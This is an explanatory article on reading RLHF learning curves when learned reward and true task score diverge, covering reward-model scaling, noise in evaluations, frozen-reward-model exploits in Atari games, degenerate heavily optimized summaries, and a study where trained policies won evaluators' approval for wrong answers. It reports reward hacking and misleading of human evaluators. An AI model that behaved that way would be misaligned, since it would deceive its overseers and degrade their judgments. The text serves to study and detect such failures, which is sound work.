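# Interpreting learning curves where learned reward and true task score come apart

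## The two curves and how each is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as summarizing a text well. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that the separate model predicts people will prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one of several stages in training current language models.

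The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for any prompt. The reward model scores outputs in place of people, and its score is the learned reward. A language model that grades outputs (an LLM judge) counts as a reward model when its grades are used in training. "Proxy reward" is a broader term that also covers hand-written scoring rules.

Learned reward almost always rises during training because training is designed to raise it. To check whether the outputs also improve, developers use a true score, the best available measure of real quality, which they keep out of training. The gap is the learned reward minus the true score, with both on the same scale. Overoptimization is training past the point where the true score peaks while the learned reward is still rising. A policy that gains learned reward through the reward model's errors, rather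 than by producing better outputs, is exploiting the reward model, which many researchers call reward hacking.

### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a loop that is still standard. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes a summary for each post in a batch, and the reward model scores each summary. An update algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and can measure each one later.

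The quantity that Stiennon and colleagues maximized was the reward model's score $r$ minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the policy at the start. The penalty grows as $\pi$ assigns a summary a higher probability than $\pi_0$ did. It keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A logged "reward" curve may show either $r$ or $R$, so a reader has to check which.

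Best-of-n sampling applies the same optimization pressure without changing any parameters. It samples n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. A larger n applies more pressure.

### Scores with no zero and no unit

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person picks output $c$ over output $r$ to

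$$P(c \succ r) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the pairs that people have judged. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero. Their unit is also arbitrary. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows algebraically that multiplying the reward weights and the "temperature" of people's choices (how random they are) by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. This is easy to miss because the usual formula fixes the temperature, or noise scale, at 1, an assumption that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states explicitly.

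A learned reward of 3.2 is hard to interpret on its own, and subtracting a 54% win rate from it gives an even less meaningful number. To address this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recentred every reward model so that the starting policy averages 0, then rescaled the learned scores until the implied preference probabilities fitted a validation set. Stiennon and colleagues instead set zero at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

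*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends reporting the gap relative to the starting policy, alongside the two separate curves. A constant offset is harmless because a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Scale is more likely to mislead, since doubling the unit of the learned reward makes the gap widen even in a healthy run. The step at which the true score starts to fall stays the same under any recentring or rescaling, so it is more reliable evidence than the size of the gap.

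### A frozen reward model and a moving policy

Most developers freeze the reward model before the policy starts training. Its loss of agreement with the true score is usually called "reward-model drift", which is slightly misleading because the change is in the policy's outputs, which move away from the data on which the reward model was accurate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the policy learns to produce exactly the outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, and that developers can hardly detect this without new labels for those outputs. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, far beyond the point where extra words help.

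*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a toy case of three outputs. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the first above the second, but gives its highest score to the rare third one. Reward and quality correlate positively on the starting policy's outputs, so the reward model would pass an audit at that stage. Average quality starts at 0.743. Light optimization raises it by shifting probability mainly from the second output to the first. Heavy optimization concentrates probability on the third, and average quality falls towards 0.4.

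Developers don't have to keep the reward model frozen during training. They can periodically collect new labels to update it, though Casper and colleagues note that doing so too often wastes the labels already paid for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a fixed reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and proposes one that adapts to the policy's internal states as training proceeds. After any such change, points on the learned-reward curve can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because the new scores have their own zero and unit.

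### Step, KL distance or learned reward as the horizontal axis

KL distance measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts. Engineers estimate it by sampling outputs from the current policy and averaging the difference in log-probability under the two models. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 2 nats, the policy's typical output has become about $e^2$, or seven, times as probable as it was at the start. (It is not a true distance, because swapping the two models changes the result.) Some logs sum it over a whole output and others average it per token, which can change the figure a hundredfold.

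Training steps are easy to log but hard to compare across runs, because a step in one run may move the policy much further than a step in another. KL distance reduces this problem because it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, this distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also found that plotting against it gives clean, repeatable curves for a fixed training method, and they fitted a formula to those curves.

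KL distance does not work as a common scale for comparing methods. For best-of-n, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 6 nats at n = 1,000, and reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance for the same gain. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither score, or change its behavior sharply while the KL distance stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a language model trained on legal reasoning, recorded a KL distance of only 0.007 at step 45, when held-out accuracy had already dropped from 0.500 to 0.333.

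In Gao and colleagues' data, reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when learned reward is on the horizontal axis. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a version of this plot, with progress on the training reward on the horizontal axis and progress on a held-out objective on the vertical axis. A healthy run follows the diagonal, and a hacking run bends below it. A companion measure, the rate of held-out progress divided by the rate of training progress, stays near 1 in a healthy run and falls towards 0 in a hacking one. Late in training this ratio becomes meaningless because the training reward has almost stopped moving, and dividing by a rate close to zero produces spikes.

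### Where a true score comes from

Human evaluation is the obvious way to measure the true score, but it is expensive. Collecting the comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues' reward model took thousands of labeler hours. Even after careful training, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also warn that when human approval is used both to train the reward model and to check the result, the errors correlate. If labelers and evaluators both overrate confident prose, for example, both curves can rise while quality falls.

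A game score is free to collect and contains no judgment error, but few tasks worth automating have one. Hidden tests are the nearest equivalent for code, but they cover only the requirements that somebody thought to test. For long agentic tasks, even running the evaluation is expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a single task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, which pushes evaluators towards small test sets.

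Scoring every checkpoint with a second reward model takes only some computing. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, so their true score was exact by definition. As they acknowledge, this setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Two reward models may also make some of the same errors, which would make the gap between the two curves look smaller than it is.

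A stronger LLM judge is also cheap to run, and more flexible, but it is still a model that an optimizer can exploit. In a production case that Wahi describes, an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate for rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Precision at finding defects, the actual job, did not change, so anyone using that judge as the true score would have recorded a large improvement that had not happened.

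### How large a dip has to be

Suppose the true score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which evaluators prefer the policy's output to a fixed reference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. Near 50% on 300 prompts, that is 2.9 percentage points. If the next checkpoint scores 3 points lower, and each checkpoint answered its own random set of prompts, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.9$, or 4.1 points. A drop of 3 points or more would then occur about one time in four even with no real change.

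Pairing the scores reduces the standard error of their difference. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and the analyst averages the prompt-by-prompt differences, so the effect of hard prompts, which lower both scores equally, cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error falls from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found roughly this improvement across many pairs of models. Even with pairing, a 3-point dip is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence.

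The remaining noise comes largely from the randomness of the answers, and averaging reduces it. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. With pairing alone, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. In those runs, the noise from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the noise from the answers. If the same ratio held for the 300 prompts, four answers per prompt at each checkpoint would reduce the error to about 1.5 points, and the 3-point dip would start to be distinguishable from noise.

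*Better Call Reward* shows why sample size matters. Its early checkpoints were evaluated on 84 examples, giving a standard error of 5.5 points, so the first drop, from 0.500 to 0.440, could easily be chance. The comparison of the model before and after training used the same 320 examples, of which 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. That imbalance is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the paper also reports a significance test for it.

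Several things make the simple formula too optimistic:

- Prompts that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than their number suggests. Miller found true errors up to three times the naive ones.
- On test sets below a few hundred items, according to *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual error bars are often far too narrow.
- A run has many checkpoints. The best-looking of twenty is probably a lucky one, and whatever follows it will look like a decline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to this situation. A simpler precaution is to pick the peak on half of the prompts and measure the fall on the other half.

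A smooth curve doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so, as Wang notes, fluctuations in the curve reflect only randomness in the answers and don't show how much the score depends on which questions happened to be in the set.

### The shapes the two curves make

With the learned reward rising throughout, the true score can do five things.

| Shape | True score | Gap |
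|---|---|---|
| Joint rise | rises at the same rate | steady |
| Widening gap | rises more slowly | grows |
| Plateau | stops rising | grows |
| Peak and fall | rises, then drops | grows, faster after the peak |
| Fall from the start | drops from the first checkpoints | grows at once |

Random noise in the reward model is enough to widen the gap between learned reward and true score. Gao and colleagues work through a reward model whose score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, each additional point of learned reward comes with half a point of real improvement, however strong the optimization. The true score peaks only if the reward model has a worse flaw, such as errors that grow as the outputs become unusual.

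Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n and similar methods, the true score either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The possible curves include one missing from the table, in which the true score first drops and then recovers. The proof does not extend to reinforcement learning, where each update builds on the last and a curve may reverse more than once. Still, because recovery is possible, an early dip may not be permanent.

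In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell over three checkpoints while the proxy reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088. Accuracy fell from the start of the recorded curve, but the first checkpoint is step 15, so a brief rise before then is possible. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen by 43 points, and the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization strictly, as the regime where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. This definition covers the two shapes with a falling true score but not the plateau. Exploitation is a broader category. Wahi observes that a policy can exploit an error in the learned reward from the first step, or use one to raise that reward while quality stays level. During a plateau, the policy may therefore be exploiting an error, or it may only have reached the limit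 of its ability or of the test.

### Overoptimization and overfitting

Overfitting and overoptimization both produce one curve that rises and another that falls, and people often confuse them. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, under the same measure. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the learned reward, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is formally a special case of overoptimization in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

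Running the frozen reward model on held-out prompts distinguishes an overfitted policy from a faulty reward model. If the learned reward rises on the training prompts but stalls on the held-out ones, the policy has overfitted, and more varied prompts should help. If it rises on both while the true score falls, the reward model is at fault, and more prompts won't help. The diagonal plot in *Predictable GRPO* compares training reward with held-out reward, so a curve that bends below the diagonal could come from either fault, and this check is needed to tell which.

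## Atari agents trained on a frozen reward model, 2018

The true score is easy to measure in Atari games because the game counts the points. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI used this to compare a learned reward with an exact true score. They trained agents on nine games without giving them the score, and blacked out the part of the screen that displays it so that no network could read it.

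### The first agents

The reward model was a small image network that took four consecutive frames as input and predicted the reward for that moment. It was trained on pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. An annotator marked the better clip in each pair. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared the points earned in the two clips, so the labels contained no human error.

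A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 from before the main training and the rest from during it. The main training had 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After every round, the annotator labeled clips of the agent's latest play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged set. The labeled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps. The agents also learned from recordings of a human game tester, and on Pong and Enduro they eventually played better than that person.

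### A new agent on the finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best of these runs in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first agents in any of the nine games, even though learning should have been easier with a fully trained reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

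*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases that DeepMind (2020) presented in a blog post, describes what the new agents did. The table shows these descriptions next to the first agents' average scores, from runs that used all 6,800 labels plus extra labels generated from the recordings.

| Game | First agents | Human player | Behavior that earned learned reward on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
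| Hero | 35,000 | 71,000 | Shots that seem to hit a spider but barely miss |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 33,000 | Moves that seem to lead to grabbing a key but don't |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 72,000 | Moves that seem to lead to capturing a suspect but don't |

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the new agents' scores but did not tabulate them, and their training curves show one run per game. The curves are good evidence that such a collapse can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted one of these plots as their example of "reward gaming", their term for exploitation. They distinguished this from "reward tampering", where an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the code.

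The new agents maximized the learned reward very well but had low game scores, so the fault was in the reward model. A low game score alone could also have meant that the agents had failed to learn, but then their learned reward would have been low too.

When people label the data, learned reward and game score may also diverge because the annotators make mistakes or want something other than what the game score measures. Ibarz and colleagues found both in separate runs with human annotators. The annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive as a result. The game score measures good play only if points are what people want.

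### Why the reward model had looked accurate

Before the frozen runs, Ibarz and colleagues had compared the learned reward with the game's own reward in games played by successful first agents. They summed both rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With program-made labels, the two totals agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over the longer stretches. The totals matched less closely over the short stretches because the reward model gave some rewards at slightly the wrong time, and the researchers traced the exploits to this imprecision.

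Clip comparisons are bad at correcting such timing errors because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the total predicted reward in each clip. Suppose the reward model gives the reward for a key five steps before the agent takes it. There are 30 possible 25-step clips that include the predicted reward, the moment the agent takes the key, or both, and 20 of them include both. In those 20 clips, the total is the same as if the timing were right, so the label does nothing to correct the error.

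The reward model gives reward when the agent approaches the key, before the agent takes it. This does no harm if the agent then takes the key. The total learned reward over 1,000 steps still matches the points, and a check on the first agent's play would find little wrong. But a new agent trained on the frozen reward model can collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key, turning away, and approaching again. Two of the three games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, also award points rarely. In many pairs of clips from these games, neither clip contained any points, so the reward model could learn little from them.

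*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a later theoretical analysis, studied how badly a policy can do when its reward model fits the training data to a given accuracy. For many reward-learning methods, it found large classes of realistic data on which a reward model can fit well and still lead to a bad policy in the worst case. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, but deep networks often do better than the worst case, so the result doesn't show how often a good fit is misleading.

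### Fresh labels and old labels

The first agents had learned well from the same kind of reward model because the annotator kept labeling clips of their recent play. Once an exploit became common, it began to appear in the randomly chosen clips. The annotator marked those clips as worse, and the next update to the reward model lowered their reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

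Agents whose reward model was updated with fresh labels also exploited it temporarily, especially when the labels were noisy. Their game score dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, and then recovered. A brief divergence can therefore be harmless in a run that keeps collecting labels, which is why refreshing the reward model can be an alternative to stopping. When the reward model is frozen, nothing in the training loop corrects the error, so a recovery is much less likely.

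Ibarz and colleagues also rescaled the changing reward model's output every 100,000 steps, so points far apart on a first agent's learned-reward curve are not directly comparable, a problem the frozen runs don't have.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), had already found that agents performed poorly when labels were gathered only at the beginning of training, instead of throughout as in its usual method. In Pong, using only early labels sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

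*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) traced the Pong failure to reward-model drift, in which the model overestimated rewards in situations that nobody had judged. On a plot, this failure would appear as a plateau rather than a collapse like the one in Hero, because the game score goes flat if neither side scores.

Three of the frozen reward models of 2018 failed even though they had labels from the whole of a successful run, including its later, better play. Such labels may therefore not be enough to fix the Pong case either. A new agent starts from different random parameters and makes different mistakes, and it can reach situations that the first agent never entered.

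### Retraining as a test

Ibarz and colleagues discussed the frozen runs in about half a page. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general test of reward models. They trained a reward model alongside a first agent, froze it, trained new agents on it from random starting points, and compared the new agents' true scores with the first agent's. A simulated annotator provided all the labels, preferring clips with a higher true reward, with some randomness.

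Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort. They varied how long the first agent trained, up to 8 million steps, with 2,000 comparisons each time. For each training length, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, for 50 retraining runs per length. Longer training improved the first agent, but the new agents did worse.

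McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of labeled clips explains this result. With 8 million steps, the first agent ran well for most of training, so most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. A new agent starts out running badly, and a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running guides it poorly. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the mix of clips directly.

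If they are right, the HalfCheetah and Hero failures differ. A HalfCheetah agent with poor guidance may never learn to run, whereas the Hero agent learned to collect the wrong reward very effectively. Both end with a low true score, which is how McKinney and colleagues define failure, so plotting the new agent's learned reward as well would help distinguish them. If the learned reward rises while the true score stays low or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward model. If both stay low, the reward model may be giving too little guidance, or the training itself may have failed.

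In a second experiment, agents clearly exploited the reward model. A wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and agents earned reward for staying inside. The first agents rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data from there and mistakenly predicted high rewards for some outside cells. With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the corresponding first agents, but almost as many did substantially worse, with scores near zero.

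McKinney and colleagues then used the average of five reward models, known as an ensemble. The five tended to make different errors outside, so averaging shrank the false high rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as its first agent. The ensemble barely changed the first agents' scores, so the first run's curves would have given no hint that one reward model was safer to reuse than the other. (Christiano and colleagues had used an ensemble of three in 2017, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model.)

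In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, however, training the first agent for longer did not significantly hurt the new ones. Past 400,000 steps, the reward model moved further from the true reward, as measured by comparing the two functions directly, but the new agents still performed well. A reward model can become less accurate without becoming easier to exploit if its errors don't affect what the agent learns to do.

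McKinney and colleagues warn that they tested only simple environments, that the Atari failures may have had a different cause, and that ensembles or shorter first runs may not help at larger scale. Their experiments are stronger evidence for retraining as a test than for either remedy.

Later papers have used similar checks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on hand-written rewards that its method had corrected with feedback. The corrected rewards mostly remained reliable with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and with longer training. In a simulated pandemic, longer training improved results. The paper still recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the correction, because the reward may become unreliable beyond that.

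*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows why the runs need separate plots. In one comparison, the reward model was frozen after an initial phase while the agent continued to train. With one seed, the predicted return rose far above anything the agent could achieve, and true performance collapsed. Only that seed was badly affected, so the average true score fell slightly, by a statistically insignificant amount, and an averaged curve would have hidden the collapse almost completely.

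### What a good first run establishes

When both curves rise together, they are good evidence about the policy that produced them but much weaker evidence about the reward model, which has only had to guide one policy through one training run. That may be enough for a developer who wants only the policy, since, as McKinney and colleagues note, the developer can keep the policy and discard the reward model. A developer who plans to reuse the reward model with a new seed, a larger policy or a stronger training algorithm needs more evidence.

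Retraining gives better evidence but takes a lot of computing. Casper and colleagues point out that the result may depend on the training algorithm, the network and the amount of computing used. A reward model that passes this test with a weak agent may still fail with a stronger one. The test also requires a true score for the new agents, and few tasks have one as exact as a game score.

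## Summaries and chat replies scored by people, 2020 to 2022

Summaries and chat replies have no game score, so their true score has to come from human judgment. OpenAI measured it directly by paying people to compare outputs from policies trained to different degrees. Anthropic relied largely on a cheaper substitute, a second reward model trained on preference data that was not used to train the first.

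### One reward model, optimized lightly and heavily

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize policies against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a range of policies against one early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the weight β of the KL penalty. Weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, and one heavily optimized policy reached 250 nats. Labelers compared summaries from policies across the range with human-written ones. Each point on the resulting curve is a separate finished run, whereas most learning curves show checkpoints of a single run.

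Both curves in this experiment are win rates against the human-written summaries, so they can be compared without rescaling. The measured win rate comes from the labelers' choices, and the predicted win rate comes from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the reward model's scores. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the measured win rate fell below the prediction and then dropped, until the two were anti-correlated.

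According to OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries had roughly the same learned reward as a human-written summary at the 99th percentile. The reward model was probably trained on few examples above that level, so its scores there were largely extrapolated.

The post also includes summaries written by the heavily optimized policy. A 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a demand for a change of "policy", followed by "pls". Its summaries of other Reddit posts followed the same template. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and almost every summary has the phrase "negatively effecting". Anyone who read three of these summaries would see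 that something had gone wrong, although they still convey the rough gist of each post, as Stiennon and colleagues note.

The pleas for help may come from a reward model error found in a separate test. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter one only about 25% of the time. The link between this error and the pleas is a guess, but heavy optimization would amplify a small bias of this kind.

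The policies behind the team's main results stopped at 14 and 18 nats. The team had also collected more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained on the early reward model, and added them to the training data for the final reward model. As in the Atari experiments, the new labels covered the kind of output that the policy had shifted toward.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the same summary as a labeler. It did so on 69.7% of pairs written by the model that training started from and 62.3% of pairs written by the trained policy. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, although the second figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The reward model's agreement may therefore have fallen because the trained policy's summaries were harder to rank, rather than because of reward-model drift.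 A fall in the reward model's agreement with labelers is a warning sign mainly when labelers still agree with each other.

### Two reward models from one set of labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a test that needs no new labels. Crowdworkers had chatted with Anthropic's models and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers split these comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's replies during training, much like a held-out test set.

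To compare the two scores, the researchers took each reward model's average score on a shared set of several thousand samples and subtracted it from that model's scores. This gives the scores the same zero point but not the same units, so a gap that opens after a long period of agreement is better evidence of a real divergence than one that widens slowly from the first step.

The reward model used for training and the held-out one gave the policy similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training model's scores were higher. This happened in all the runs. Lambert describes the start of this divergence as the point where improvements stop transferring. Bai and colleagues report that the scores diverged, but not that the held-out score fell, so the result fits a widening gap or a plateau better than a peak. The 150,000 figure is specific to their setup, which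 capped replies at 32 tokens in these experiments.

Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust. The comparison somewhat favors the large reward models used in training, because the scoring model was also large and may have shared their errors.

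They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a later policy taken during its training. They expressed the results as Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. One unit of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points. The ratings rose substantially, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

Much of this shortfall came from measuring different outputs, not from exploitation. The predictions were based on single replies to prepared prompts, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on those conversations, a large part of the discrepancy disappeared. The rest may reflect errors in the reward model, or it may arise because the sizes of preferences don't always add up. If A beats B by 2 units and B beats C by 2, A may beat C by less than 4. Before attributing a gap to exploitation, a developer should check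 that both curves come from the same outputs.

### Reward and the square root of KL distance

Bai and colleagues found that learned reward in all their runs rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL distance, at least early in training. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the KL distance.

They explain this with a series expansion. For a single prompt, write the trained policy as a small change to the starting one, $\pi = \pi_0(1 + \varepsilon h)$. The function $h$ is positive for outputs that became more probable and negative for those that became less so, and it averages zero over the starting policy's outputs. To leading order, with averages taken over those same outputs,

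$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h), \qquad \Delta r \approx \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$$

KL distance grows with the square of the change and reward grows in proportion to it. Eliminating $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Delta r \approx \rho\,\sigma_r \sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of reward scores among the starting policy's outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and the score.

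The argument assumes a small change, but the KL distances in these runs, typically below 100 nats, were not always small. Bai and colleagues present the argument's wider implications as conjecture. They hoped that predictable curves would make unexpected behavior easier to detect, and a sudden bend would be worth investigating. But the derivation does not require the reward to be correct. A smooth learned-reward curve is therefore not evidence of quality, because a policy that gains reward through an error can follow the same straight line.

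### Errors that both reward models share

Splitting the data reveals errors that depend on which comparisons landed in which half. If the labels are biased, or if both halves lack the same kind of example, the two reward models will probably make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these shared mistakes make their test inconclusive.

One of their earlier policies shows how this could happen. It gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the labels held plenty of information about what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. The policy's harmlessness score reached the upper tail of the training data, while its helpfulness score stayed in the ordinary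 range. A reward model trained on the other half of these labels would presumably have scored the therapy replies highly too. Plotting the two kinds of prompt separately exposed the imbalance, which an average over all prompts could have hidden.

In another example, which the researchers wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is fluent and detailed but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's reward models strongly favored the fluent reply. The example was unlike the model-written text in the reward models' training data, but if a policy learned to write this way, a second reward model of the same kind would be unlikely to detect the problem.

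Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. They repeated this at three model sizes and for several tasks, including Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. On ordinary validation examples, the 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy.

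Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model for best-of-n and had the others score its top choices. Reward models built on the same pretrained model as the first scored those choices higher than those built on different ones. The difference persisted at larger sizes. On the Reddit task, agreement between reward models also fell during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's test may understate exploitation, because both of its reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data.

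Ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. A reward model with a different pretraining seed makes a better check, but it can't remove errors that come from the preference data. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that failed to answer the user.

A held-out reward model is better at detecting exploitation of the learned reward than at ruling it out. If its score stops rising while the learned reward climbs, and both models score the same outputs on comparable scales, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the learned reward that the held-out model doesn't share. If both scores rise together, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting an error that both models share. A judge with different training data and a different design is less likely to share that error, although even strong judges of different kinds can disagree.

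### Approval without correctness

The labelers in OpenAI's experiment could see that the degenerate summaries were bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where mistakes are harder to spot. They separately measured the reward used in training, the approval of human evaluators, and correctness according to an answer key or a full set of program tests.

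One task was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had written them.

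For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks evaluators wrote in a pilot study. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

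| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

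The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, as one would expect if nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

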